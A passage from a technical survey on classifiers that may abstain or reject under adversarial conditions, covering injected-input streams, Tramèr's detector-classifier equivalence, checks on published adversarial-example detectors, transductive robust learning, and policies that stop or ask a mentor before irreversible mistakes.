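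For any α between 0 and 1/3, the algorithm makes on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and d²·T^(1−α) expected abstentions on clean inputs, up to logarithmic factors. At α = 1/4, both powers of T equal T^(3/4). With T = 1,000,000 and d = 10, the abstention bound d²·T^(3/4) is then about 3.2 million, which exceeds the number of rounds, so the guarantee becomes useful only for much longer streams.

*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* uses "robust witnesses", which are small sets of earlier labelled inputs about which the learner would become much less uncertain if the new input turned out to have an unexpected label. The learner adds up its uncertainty over all small sets in its history and predicts only if a mistake would reduce this total by a fixed amount. For half-spaces in the plane, the total number of mistakes and abstentions on clean inputs over T rounds is on the order of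 T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, or 10,000 for a million rounds.

Earlier work showed that learners that always answer can't reliably learn half-spaces in the plane if an attacker may add correctly labelled training inputs. In that setting, the attacker can add many inputs to cause an error on one chosen target. In a stream, each such attack takes many rounds and causes only one error.

### Counting instead of estimating

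Later in 2026, Blanchard and colleagues found the best possible trade-off for adversaries that don't react. They first show why the learner can't replace ρ_k with frequencies in its history. The natural estimate of ρ₁ is the share of past inputs whose labels can't be determined from the other labels. An adversary can inject a million copies of one labelled input, and the label of each copy is then determined by the others. This drives the estimate towards zero, although the learner knows no more than before.

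The remedy is to count sets without dividing by the length of the history. A set of earlier inputs is free if classifiers in C can label it in every possible way while agreeing with the labels of all the other earlier inputs. The history potential is the sum of β^|U| over all free sets U, for a small β, including the empty set, which contributes 1. Copies of an old input don't reduce the contribution of free sets elsewhere in the history.

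For intervals, suppose the history has n different inputs, all with label 0. Each input is free, and so is each pair of neighbours, so the potential is 1 + nβ + (n − 1)β². If a new input between two of these had label 1, only that input and its two neighbours would be free, singly or in pairs, and the potential would be 1 + 3β + 3β². As before, the learner predicts only if one of the labels would reduce the potential to at most three quarters of its current value. With β = 0.001, it abstains on new inputs that fall between old ones until it has seen about 340 inputs, and then predicts 0. A mistake after 1,000 inputs would reduce the potential from about 2 to about 1.

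New inputs can also raise this potential, by a factor of at most 1 + β per round. Each mistake multiplies it by at most 3/4, and it never falls below 1. The growth over T rounds therefore allows at most about 3.5·β·T mistakes.

To bound abstentions on clean inputs, we call an input in the history bad if the learner would have abstained on it had it arrived last. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no history contains more than about 2d/β bad inputs. Since the clean inputs arrive in random order, the ith one is bad with probability at most about 2d/(βi). Adding up these probabilities bounds the expected number of clean abstentions by order (d/β)·log T. A version that gives older inputs more weight removes the logarithm.

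For any α from 0 up to but not including 1, the refined learner makes on the order of

T^α mistakes and d·T^(1−α) expected clean abstentions.

Blanchard and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound by running d copies of the tree problem at once, so no learner can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor for every class of VC dimension d. With T = 1,000,000 and d = 10, setting α = 1/3 gives figures of 100 mistakes and 100,000 clean abstentions. Balancing the two gives √(dT), or about 3,160 of each. When the learner knows P, the figures are 480 mistakes and two clean abstentions.

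These figures leave out the constants, which are large. For the simpler version with β = √(d/T), the explicit bounds are about 10,900 mistakes and 39,000 expected clean abstentions in a million rounds. The lower bound, with its constant included, is only about three errors in total. The result therefore establishes how errors grow with T and d, but not how many a learner must make on a particular stream.

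The learner is impractical to run, because a history of a million inputs has about 10^53 subsets of size ten. Blanchard and colleagues leave efficient algorithms as an open problem. A developer who needs a working system would do better with a learner designed for a simple class, such as the one for rectangles.

### Adversaries that react

An oblivious adversary fixes all its injections, and the rounds in which they arrive, before the stream starts. An adaptive adversary, such as a spammer who checks which messages got through, can base each injection on the earlier clean inputs and on what the learner did with them.

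If the learner knows P, it makes no difference whether the adversary is adaptive, because each clean input is a fresh draw from P whatever happened before. If the learner doesn't know P, the argument about bad inputs fails, because it reorders the clean inputs while keeping the injected ones unchanged. Under a different order, an adaptive adversary would have seen different inputs at each point and might have injected something else.

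Yu and Blanchard handle adaptive adversaries for classes with a finite reduction dimension. A class has reduction dimension D if the version spaces that a limited number of labelled examples could produce differ in at most n^D ways on n inputs. When D is finite, a learner can ensure that its estimates are accurate for every version space an adversary could lead it to. Half-spaces have a finite reduction dimension.

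Blanchard and colleagues improve the result by compressing the information in each guessed clean sample, which leaves the learner far fewer guesses to combine. For half-spaces in p dimensions, they obtain on the order of T^α + p⁵·log⁵ T mistakes and p⁵·T^(1−α)·log⁵ T expected clean abstentions. The growth in T is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. But for p = 9 and a million rounds, p⁵·log⁵ T is about 30 billion, far more than the number of rounds, so the guarantee is empty at this scale. No one yet knows whether learners can handle adaptive adversaries for every class with a finite VC dimension.

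The next table compares the guarantees. It leaves out constants and, where P is unknown, logarithmic factors.

| Source | P | Classes | Adversary | Mistakes | Clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | known | finite d | adaptive | d² log T | d |
| Blanchard and colleagues | known | finite d | adaptive | d log T | constant |
| Goel and colleagues | unknown | d = 1 | adaptive | T^α | T^(1−α) |
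| *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* | unknown | half-spaces in the plane | adaptive | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Yu and Blanchard | unknown | finite d | oblivious | T^(3α) | d²·T^(1−α) |
| Blanchard and colleagues | unknown | finite d | oblivious | T^α | d·T^(1−α) |
| Blanchard and colleagues | unknown | half-spaces in p dimensions | adaptive | T^α + p⁵ | p⁵·T^(1−α) |

### Labels that stay hidden after an abstention

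In the basic model, the learner sees the correct label in every round. This is realistic if a person labels each input on which the system abstains. If the system discards the input instead, the label may never be known. With censored feedback, the learner sees the label only when it has made a prediction.

When the learner knows P, it loses nothing, because the weighted-potential learner changes its version space only after a mistake, and it always sees the label after a mistake.

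When P is unknown, the learner's own decisions determine which inputs in its history have labels. The labelled inputs are no longer in random order, so the argument about bad inputs fails. Blanchard and colleagues therefore keep every input without its label and count the subsets that the current version space shatters. The learner uses labels only after mistakes, and it discards its labels at regular intervals to limit the number of version spaces the proof must cover. For T = 1,000,000, d = 10 and β = √(d/T), the interval is about 43,700 rounds.

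For oblivious adversaries, the trade-off stays the same up to constants, apart from an additional d·log³(2T) clean abstentions. For the same T and d, this extra term is about 30,500, nearly ten times √(dT), so it becomes negligible only in much longer streams. The guarantee for adaptive adversaries and classes with a finite reduction dimension also extends to censored feedback.

### Compared with seeing the whole test set

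A batch learner can detect that 300 test inputs lie in one gap and reject them before it makes any errors. When the first of these inputs reaches a stream learner, the others haven't arrived, so the learner can't determine whether it is an attack. Even so, the total numbers of errors and of rejected ordinary inputs grow at the same rate for both learners. The batch learner Rejectron has error and rejection rates on the order of √(d/n), up to a logarithmic factor, so on n test inputs it makes about √(dn) errors and rejects about as many ordinary inputs. With a million test inputs, a million clean labelled training inputs, d = 10 and δ = 0.05, its bound is about 20,500 for each. The simpler stream learner has similar bounds of 10,900 errors and 39,000 rejections, and it needs no clean training data.

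Both of Rejectron's bounds hold against a white-box adversary. The stream learner's bound of 10,900 mistakes holds against any adversary, but its bound of 39,000 abstentions on clean inputs holds only against an oblivious one. The stream learner also needs correct labels quickly. If they arrive a day late, an attacker can repeat a successful input all day before the learner receives its correct label.

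The choice between the two models therefore depends largely on when the system has to answer and whether it receives the correct label afterwards. The computer that predicts branches must act immediately and soon receives the correct answer, so the stream model suits it. A platform that filters private messages may never receive their correct labels, so it can run a batch learner each night but can't use a stream learner that needs feedback on its mistakes.

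## Small perturbations: whether permission to reject makes robustness easier

The learners so far face an adversary who may submit any input. A weaker adversary starts from a genuine input x and may move it only a small distance r, too little to change the correct label. For images, a common measure of distance is the largest change to any colour value. These values run from 0 to 255, so r = 8/255 lets the adversary change each value by up to 8.

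A classifier that always answers has no defence against arbitrary inputs, but it can withstand small perturbations by giving the same label to every input near x. The reject option is therefore not essential for small perturbations, and researchers disagree about how much it helps.

### Robust error with and without a reject option

For a classifier that always answers, the robust error at distance r is the probability, over inputs x drawn from P, that the classifier mislabels x or some other input within r of x.

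Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, extends this definition to selective classifiers, which he calls detectors. A detector fails on x if

- it does not give x itself the correct label, or
- it gives a wrong label to some input within r of x.

Rejecting an unaltered input therefore counts as a full error, so a detector that rejects everything has a robust error of 100%. Rejecting an altered input is never an error, however small the alteration. PQ learning treats altered inputs the same way but counts errors and rejections separately, whereas this definition combines them in one number.

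Suppose a filter computes a score for each message. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is −2 for ordinary messages and 2 for spam. The filter predicts spam for scores above 0, and an adversary can move any score by up to 1. The table shows what happens if the filter rejects scores close to 0.

| Rejects scores within | Unaltered messages rejected | Unaltered messages wrong | Wrong after an attack | Robust error |
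|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never rejects) | 0% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 15.7% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 15.9% |

Rejecting scores within 0.5 of the boundary cuts the robust error from 15.9% to 6.7%, but raises the filter's failure rate on unaltered messages from 2.3% to 6.7%. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove that in their two-class model, a classifier with a reject option can become more robust only by doing worse on ordinary inputs, whatever method chooses the region to reject. The gain can still be larger than the loss. *Playing it Safe* (2019) rejects images close to the decision boundary of a network that classifies CIFAR-10 images into ten categories. A narrow rejection region lowered the error under attack by more than it raised the error on ordinary images.

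The last row of the table shows a weakness of the combined measure. Rejecting scores within 1 of the boundary reduces wrong answers under attack to 2.3%, but the robust error is as high as it would be without rejection. A developer who considers an error ten times as bad as a review might well prefer that setting.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

In the table, the best robust error with rejection is 6.7%. A filter that never rejects has the same robust error against an adversary who can move scores by only 0.5. Tramèr proves in general that permission to reject at most doubles the distance at which a given robust error can be achieved.

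Suppose we have a detector that is robust at distance r. We can build a classifier that always answers and is robust at distance r/2. The classifier works as follows on a possibly altered input x̂.

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search the inputs within r/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is none, guess.

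To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust on an input x, and the adversary moves x by at most r/2 to x̂. The search always finds an accepted input, because the detector accepts x and x lies within r/2 of x̂. Any accepted input x′ that it finds is also within r/2 of x̂, so by the triangle inequality x′ is within r of x. The detector never gives a wrong label that close to x, so the label of x′ is correct. If the detector accepts x̂ itself, its label is correct for the same reason.

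The classifier therefore succeeds at distance r/2 on every x where the detector succeeds at distance r, so its robust error at r/2 is no higher than the detector's at r. Its error on unaltered inputs is also no higher than the detector's.

With r = 8/255, suppose a colour value in the original image is 100 and the adversary raises it to 104. The search may then change it by up to 4 in either direction, so it covers values from 100 to 108. All of these are within 8 of the original value, where the detector is still reliable.

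Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. If we send each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect one or two flipped bits but can correct only one. In general, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

### Turning a classifier into a detector

The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at r/2, we accept x̂ if the classifier gives the same label to every input within r/2 of x̂, and reject it otherwise. This is the rule of rejecting inputs near the boundary, with width r/2.

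If the classifier is robust at r/2 on an input x, it gives the correct label everywhere within r/2 of x, so the detector accepts x with that label. If an adversary moves x to a point x̂ at most r away, the midpoint between them is within r/2 of both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly, so if the detector accepts x̂, it must give x̂ the same label.

Tramèr states this for any metric, but the argument needs a midpoint, which exists for the usual distances between images but not for every metric. The construction also loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs because the detector rejects every unaltered input on which the classifier isn't robust, even if the classifier labels it correctly, as in the filter example.

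### The cost of the search

Neither construction is practical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each may change by up to 4 in either direction, there are about 10^2,931 images to search. For a neural network, no known shortcut is guaranteed to find an accepted image or prove that none exists. The equivalence therefore does not show whether a detector could be much faster than an equally good classifier.

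However, the constructions need no new training data. They use the trained detector or classifier as it is and do all the extra computation when an input arrives. So a robust detector at r needs at least as many examples as a robust classifier at r/2. Known trade-offs between robustness and accuracy on ordinary inputs also carry over to detectors, but computational hardness results don't, because the classifier we build from a detector is slow.

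Tramèr argues that data limits current robust classifiers more than computing power does. The standard method is adversarial training, which repeatedly alters the training images so that the network misclassifies them, then trains it on the altered images. On CIFAR-10 this can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the remaining errors come from a failure to generalize. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether unlimited computation at test time would help, though it provably does for some artificial distributions.

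### Checking the claims of published detectors

The equivalence helps us judge a detector that nobody has broken yet. Suppose one group claims a classifier with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 4/255, and another claims a detector with 90% at 8/255. Experts would distrust the first claim, because the best such classifier in 2021 reached about 79% without additional training data. The second claim deserves the same scrutiny, because Tramèr's theorem shows that it implies a classifier as good as the first, although a slow one.

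He applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known, though none of the papers claimed a breakthrough in robust classification. For example, Miller and others claimed in 2019 that their CIFAR-10 detector had a robust accuracy of 75% at a distance of 2.9, measured as the straight-line distance between images. The best known classifier reached 30% at half that distance, 1.45.

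Most of these papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks designed to fool a classifier without a reject option. Such a test shows that the detector recognizes those attacks. An adaptive attack searches directly for an input that the detector accepts and the classifier mislabels. When other researchers later tried stronger attacks, several of the detectors failed completely.

Applying the test to a new detector requires its robust error, which includes rejections of unaltered inputs. Papers often report three separate rates instead, and their sum is an upper bound on the robust error. In 2021, Raghuram and others reported a CIFAR-10 detector with a 5% error rate on ordinary images. It wrongly rejected up to 20% of ordinary images and missed up to 19% of attacks at distance 4. These rates sum to 44%, so its robust accuracy should be at least 56%. The best classifier at distance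 2 reached a robust accuracy of only 10%. Either the detector was a breakthrough or the attacks used to evaluate it were too weak, although they included adaptive ones.

For this calculation, the developer needs the rates at the threshold the system will use. A score that summarizes all thresholds, such as the area under a curve, doesn't give those rates.

If an ordinary "3" and an ordinary "8" are within r of each other, no detector can be robust on both, because it would have to answer "8" on the second image, which is a wrong answer within r of the first. Raghuram and others reported at least 74% robust accuracy on handwritten digits at a distance of 8.9. This is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so the claim can't hold against a strong enough adversary.

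For a few methods, robust accuracy is proved mathematically, so the figures can't be wrong in this way. For these methods, the factor of two matches what researchers have achieved. Tramèr compares a certified classifier with 39% robust accuracy at 4/255 to a certified detector with 37% at 8/255. When the distances are doubled to 8/255 and 16/255, the figures are 33% and 32%. This detector is also fast, so a practical method can come close to the slow construction.

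### Requiring an answer after tiny changes

Because rejecting an altered input carries no penalty, a detector could score well even if it rejects a photograph merely re-saved at slightly lower quality. Under a stricter rule, the detector must give the correct label within a smaller distance r₀ of the original. It may reject only inputs between r₀ and r from the original, and it must never give a wrong label within r.

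By the same reasoning, a detector that satisfies this rule gives a classifier that is robust at distance (r + r₀)/2. Suppose the adversary moves x by that much, and the classifier searches within (r − r₀)/2 of the altered input. The search region contains a point on the straight line back to x that is at distance r₀ from x, and the detector has to accept it. The whole region is within r of x, so any input accepted there has the correct label. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at (r + r₀)/2 gives such a detector, which accepts an input only if the label stays the same within (r − r₀)/2 of it.

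With r = 8/255 and r₀ = 2/255, the detector is equivalent to a classifier robust at 5/255, so permission to reject extends the distance by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2. In the filter example, if the filter must answer after any move of up to 0.5, its best robust error against moves of up to 1 rises from 6.7% to 10.6%. When r₀ equals r, rejection gives no advantage.

This stricter rule suits a system whose inputs often undergo small, benign changes such as compression. It also gives some protection against an adversary who only wants to cause rejections, a threat that a later section covers.

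### Large moves in a few directions

Tramèr's theorem concerns an adversary who can move an input in any direction, up to a fixed distance. In *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) study an adversary who can move an input any distance, but only in restricted directions. The reject option makes a decisive difference against this second adversary.

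A neural network first turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and then classifies the features. A tiny change to the image can change the features a lot. Balcan and colleagues therefore let the adversary move the features of an input any distance, but only along a random line through them or, more generally, within a random low-dimensional subspace. The adversary knows the subspace but can't choose it. They also see this as a model of changes such as brightness or contrast, which can be large without affecting the correct label.

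Any classifier that always answers fails against this adversary. Consider a ball in feature space so large that nearly all ordinary inputs lie close to its centre. The classifier divides the whole ball among its classes, so at least one class gets no more than half of the volume. For nearly every input of that class, a ball of the same size around the input overlaps almost entirely with the first, so a random point in it has a different label with a probability of at least about 1/2. Picking such a point amounts to picking a random direction and then a distance. The adversary may choose the distance, so it succeeds on these inputs with at least the same probability. With ten classes, one of them gets no more than a tenth of the volume, and the adversary succeeds with a probability of at least about 90%.

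This argument doesn't depend on how well the classifier separates ordinary inputs. Bending the boundary to protect one class only exposes another.

With a reject option, a simple rule is enough. The learner finds the training input whose features are nearest to those of the new input. If the distance is less than a threshold τ, it returns that training input's label, and otherwise it rejects. To cause an error, the adversary must bring the features within τ of a training input from another class. Most of the space is far from all training inputs, so once a random line leaves its own class, it usually passes only through points that the rule rejects.

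Suppose that every training input of another class is at least 10τ away. In two dimensions, a random line through the input passes within τ of a given one of them with a probability of up to 6.4%. In three dimensions, this falls to 0.5%, and in ten dimensions to about 0.00000003%. Even with 50,000 training inputs of other classes, the adversary would then succeed with a probability of at most about 0.0013%. In general, for m training inputs, features in p dimensions, a subspace of dimension k and a distance of at least D to the other classes, Balcan and colleagues bound the error by

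m · ( cτ / (D·√(1 − k/p)) )^(p − k),

where c is a constant and τ must be small compared with D·√(1 − k/p). If k is close to p, the adversary can move almost anywhere and the bound becomes useless.

A smaller τ also makes the classifier reject more ordinary inputs. These rejections stay rare if each class forms clusters dense enough that nearly every ordinary input lies within τ of a training input. The developer can set a penalty for each rejection and choose τ to minimize errors plus rejection penalties. Balcan and colleagues give a method that provably approaches the best τ, although the rejection rate can jump when τ changes slightly.

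They tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with 512 features and an adversary that could move along one random line. A linear classifier on features from supervised training misclassified 5.6% of ordinary images, but the adversary succeeded on 100%. After they removed training images too close to another class, the nearest-neighbour rule with τ = 2 had a 4.8% error rate under attack and rejected 3.3% of ordinary images. Counting those rejections as errors gives a total of at most 8.1%. The results were worse with features learned without labels, where the rule had a 3.1% error rate under attack but rejected 49.9% of ordinary images.

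Rejecting inputs near the boundary, as the filter does, wouldn't protect the linear classifier. A large enough move puts the features far beyond the boundary, where the rule would accept them.

The attack in this experiment changes the features directly, whereas a real attacker changes the image and may be able to steer the features towards another class instead of along a random line. Balcan and colleagues allow for some steering. If no subspace is more than κ times as likely as under a uniform choice, the error bound grows by a factor of order κ. But they do not show that real attacks on images satisfy this condition, so the result is better evidence about which rejection rules can work than about the safety of a particular network.

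### Why the two results are compatible

Tramèr's construction fails against this second adversary at the step that uses the triangle inequality. That step requires the adversary to move x by at most r/2 to reach x̂. The search then moves at most r/2 from x̂ to x′, so x′ is within r of x, and the detector is robust to changes of that size.

The adversary moves along a random line in feature space, but the search isn't given that line. Searching in other directions may turn up an accepted input of any class, because the detector's guarantee covers only moves along the line. Limiting the search to half the adversary's distance doesn't help either, because that distance is unlimited. If the classifier were given the line, it could search along that line alone and would usually recover the correct class.

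Montasser mentions small adversarial stickers that fool self-driving cars when attached to traffic signs. The size of the altered patch is a natural measure of such an attack, but it doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, because two small stickers in opposite corners of a sign don't fit into one patch of twice the size. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar equivalence holds for patches.

Permission to reject at most doubles the distance at which a classifier can be robust if the adversary can move equally far in every direction. It can help far more if the adversary can move any distance but only in a narrow range of directions, because the classifier can then reject the large regions where no ordinary inputs occur.

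### Seeing the altered test inputs instead of rejecting

Earlier sections let the learner see the unlabelled test inputs in advance and abstain on some of them. For small perturbations, seeing the inputs in advance can be enough by itself. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) describes a learner that answers on every input.

The learner receives n labelled training inputs. Nature draws n test inputs from the same distribution, and a white-box adversary moves each of them by at most r. The learner sees the altered test inputs without labels, and looks for a classifier h in the class C that meets two conditions:

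- within r of every training input, h gives the correct label everywhere;
- within r of every altered test input, h gives the same label everywhere, whichever label that is.

It then labels each test input with h.

The second condition lets the learner undo the attack without knowing the original inputs. The original x lies somewhere within r of the altered input, so h gives both the same label. If h errs on the altered input, it would also have erred on the original. The originals are ordinary inputs from the training distribution, and h makes no mistakes on the training data, so it rarely errs on them. The splitting argument that limited Rejectron's rejections now limits errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on the altered inputs is at most

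(1/n) · [ d · log(2n) + log(1/δ) ],

with logarithms to base 2. For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.18%, with no rejections at all. Rejectron's bounds for the same figures are about 5.9% for errors and 5.9% for rejections, but Rejectron allows the adversary to replace inputs completely. An arbitrary replacement carries no information about the original input, so this learner's method wouldn't work there.

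The adversary may also move the training inputs by up to r, as long as their labels stay correct. The VC dimension d can be replaced by a smaller number that depends on the perturbations. For an extreme example, suppose there are only ten possible inputs, all within r of one another, and C can label them in every way, so d = 10. A classifier that gives the same label to everything within r of an input must label all ten alike, so the smaller number is 1.

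### The weaker benchmark

The guarantee assumes that some classifier h in C makes no errors when inputs move by up to 2r, although the adversary can move them by only r. An altered input may be r away from the original, and the learner requires a constant label within another r of it, so h may need to give the correct label up to 2r from the original.

For example, suppose half of all men weigh 160 pounds and have label 0, and the other half weigh 180 and have label 1. C contains the rules that predict 1 above some weight. If the adversary can change a weight by up to 4 pounds, the rule that predicts 1 above 170 meets both conditions, since it would withstand changes of 8. If the adversary can change a weight by up to 8 pounds, this rule still never errs. But when a test weight is altered to 168, a rule must give the same label to every weight from 160 to 176. The training data also requires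 it to predict 0 up to 168 and 1 from 172. No rule meets both conditions, so the learner fails even though a perfect robust rule exists.

When no classifier is perfect at 2r, the learner minimizes whichever is larger, the share of training inputs that violate the first condition or the share of test inputs that violate the second. Its error rate is then at most twice the lowest robust error at distance 2r, plus a term of order √(d/n). In the example with changes of 8 pounds, any rule fails on at least half of all men at distance 16, so the bound reaches 100% and is uninformative.

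Learners that must commit to a classifier before they see the test inputs can compete with the best robust error at r itself, though for some classes they must use classifiers outside C. The known methods need a number of examples exponential in d. Montasser and colleagues describe the algorithm as practically impossible to implement and leave open whether better methods exist.

In ordinary learning, we could label a single new input by adding it to a batch of inputs from the training data and running the transductive learner on the batch. This doesn't work against an adversary, who could concentrate on the new input because the others would be unaltered. In a real test batch, the adversary has to find changes that cause errors on many inputs at once. The guarantee therefore doesn't protect any particular input. With 100,000 test inputs, an error rate of 0.18% allows 180 errors, and these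 may be on exactly the inputs the adversary cares about.

Montasser and colleagues suggest training neural networks adversarially on both sets of images, so that the network fits the labelled training images robustly and gives stable labels around the unlabelled test images.

### Adversarially trained networks that may reject

In practice, most robust networks come from adversarial training, and developers add a reject option by setting a threshold on an uncertainty score. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, tested how well this works. They trained networks with six existing methods and one new one, and attacked the test images with changes of up to 8/255.

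They summarize each network by the share of all inputs that it accepts and mislabels, averaged over all rejection thresholds. A lower number is better. A network can do badly because it makes many errors or because its score fails to rank the errors as more uncertain than the right answers.

More robust networks weren't always better at rejecting their errors. On CIFAR-10, a recent method called IKL-AT had an average accuracy of 69.9% on ordinary and attacked images, compared with 68.1% for standard adversarial training. But its share of accepted errors was also slightly higher, at 8.0% compared with 7.9%. With one type of training data, three of the existing methods could answer only 18% to 26% of attacked images if their error rate had to be at most 5%.

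The new method, evidential adversarial training, is meant to make the uncertainty score robust. For each class, the network outputs an amount of evidence of at least 0. We add 1 to each amount and divide by the new total to get probabilities. If an image has 90 units of evidence for "cat" and none for the nine other classes, the probability of "cat" is 91/100. With no evidence for any class, each has a probability of 10/100, and the uncertainty is at its maximum. During training, an attack searches for the small change to each image that most distorts the logarithms of these amounts, and the training procedure penalizes the distortion. On CIFAR-10, the method had an average accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 70.3% for the best existing method, and lowered the share of accepted errors from 7.7% to 6.5%.

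The advantage was less consistent on CIFAR-100. With the simplest way of varying the training images, the new method was less accurate under attack than IKL-AT (27.8% compared with 30.8%) and had a higher share of accepted errors. With another way, it had higher average accuracy than IKL-AT and a lower share of accepted errors.

These figures probably overstate how well rejection would work against an adversary who also tried to avoid it. The main test, AutoAttack, is a standard collection of strong attacks designed to change the predicted label, not to keep the uncertainty score below the rejection threshold. On CIFAR-10, the new method's score ranked a random error as more uncertain than a random correct answer 97% of the time under AutoAttack, but only 86% of the time on ordinary images. An adversary who targeted the score would be unlikely to make errors easier to recognize than they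 are on ordinary images.

This is probably because AutoAttack leaves an image unchanged when it can't change the label. The network's correct answers then come from unaltered images, on which it is confident. A simpler attack, PGD, alters every image in 100 small steps that each increase the network's loss. IKL-AT's accuracy was about 60% under PGD, compared with 56% under AutoAttack. Yet the share of accepted errors was higher under PGD, at 14.1% compared with 12.1% for one type of training data. An attack that causes fewer errors overall can therefore lead to a higher share of accepted errors when the classifier may reject.

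The comparison between training methods is still informative, because every network faced the same attacks, and the new method also did best on average under PGD. But a developer who wants to know how often an attacker will succeed has to fix the rejection threshold first, then search for a change within r to each test image that makes the network accept and mislabel it. If the system must also answer after tiny changes, the developer should also search for changes within r₀ that make the network reject the image.

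## Systems that generate text or act: withholding an output, stopping and asking

The classifiers in the earlier sections give each input one label, only one label is correct, and a wrong label doesn't change which inputs come next. Other systems can differ on all three points. A program that drives a car partly determines what it will see next, and a single bad turn may be impossible to undo. A program that writes text usually has many acceptable outputs.

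### Stopping a program that imitates an expert

*Learning When to Stop* is about learning a policy, a program that chooses an action in each situation, from an expert's demonstrations. The learner receives m demonstrations from a training environment, including the expert's actions. It also receives n recordings of the same expert in a test environment, which show the situations but not the actions. Dashcam footage from a new city, for example, shows where good drivers went but not how they turned the wheel. The same actions may have completely different effects in the test environment, as they would on an icy road.

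This is PQ learning with whole runs in place of single inputs. The learner returns a policy and a rule for stopping it, and the aim is to meet two conditions:

- In the training environment, the policy stops early in at most a fraction ε of its runs.
- In the test environment, its expected cost before it stops is at most ε higher than the expert's would be under the same stopping rule.

If the learner runs Rejectron separately for each step, as described earlier, errors and rejections add up over the H steps of a run. The tolerance at each step must then be H times smaller, which requires H² times as many demonstrations. A drive of 1,000 steps would require a million times as many.

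The paper's main algorithm, SeqRejectron, avoids this factor by checking whole runs. For policies that don't act at random, it works as follows.

1. List the candidate policies that match the expert's action at every step of every demonstration, and pick one of them to run.
2. Pick a small set of other policies from the list as validators.
3. Run the chosen policy as long as every validator would take the same action, and stop at the first disagreement.

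The expert's own policy is assumed to be on the list. The running policy could depart from the expert before any validator disagrees with it. Using every policy on the list as a validator would prevent this, but the program might then stop almost everywhere.

A small set of validators is enough because of a symmetry. Suppose we draw 20 validators and one challenger independently from the same distribution over the list. On any recorded run, each of the 21 policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the running policy. So the probability that the challenger disagrees before all the validators is at most 1/21, or 4.8%. By the minimax theorem, there is therefore a single way of drawing validators that works against every challenger, including the unknown expert. Needless stops are rare because all the validators agree with the expert on all the demonstrations, and a small set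 of such policies will seldom disagree on a new run from the same environment.

Suppose there are a million candidate policies, a million demonstrations and a million recordings, with δ = 5% and a 5% tolerance for missed departures. If the learner computes the validators exactly, the theorem limits early stops in the training environment to 0.8% of runs. The extra cost in the test environment is at most 8.1% of a run's maximum cost. If the only cost is a crash, which can happen once per run, the crash rate can exceed the expert's by at most 8.1 percentage points. The number of steps doesn't appear in these bounds but can still matter indirectly, because longer runs may have a higher maximum cost, and there are far more candidate policies if a policy may use a different rule at every step.

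A car may incur a low cost before stopping but still stop somewhere dangerous, such as on a railway crossing. *Learning When to Stop* therefore also considers a handover, in which the expert takes control when the policy stops. It compares the cost of the whole run with that of an expert who drove all the way, so leaving the expert in a hopeless position counts against the policy. For deterministic policies, the validators protect against this too, because a policy that stops before it departs from the expert has done exactly what the expert would have done up to that point.

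Some experts randomize their actions, so two policies may differ slightly at every step without any single difference being large enough to justify stopping. The algorithm then adds up the differences between their action probabilities and stops when the total passes a threshold. This takes more data. Even for a single step, the number of demonstrations must grow at least as 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for deterministic policies, and the proven upper bound can grow as 1/ε⁵. Nobody has an efficient implementation of this version.

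The main limitation is that someone must record the same expert in the test environment before the policy runs there. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who alters the road signs after the recordings are made. It limits how often the policy stops in the test environment only if that environment is close to the training one. The paper lists only theoretical results.

### Asking a mentor before an irreversible mistake

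A program that can ask a person for help while it runs needs no demonstrations in advance. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that receives one input in each of T rounds. It either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities across rounds is the chance of avoiding it throughout. The agent never sees the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

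Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Both regret and the share of rounds with a query should approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. This is stricter than the goal for streams of labels, where a learner could make 480 mistakes in a million rounds and still do well.

The agent needs some basis for applying the mentor's answer to a new input. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that if the agent copies the mentor's action from another input, the chance of catastrophe rises by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as safe for a 3.1 mm spot.

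Even with this assumption, the goal is impossible in general. Any agent whose share of queries goes to zero has a worst-case regret that approaches 1, which means it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

To see why, suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, L = 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times in a million rounds. Suppose also that the interval is split into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other's risk rises from zero at the edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. The safe action is chosen at random for each section, so an answer in one section doesn't help in the others. The agent never asks in at least 9,000 of the sections and can only guess there. It takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore about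 e^(−11), or roughly 0.001%.

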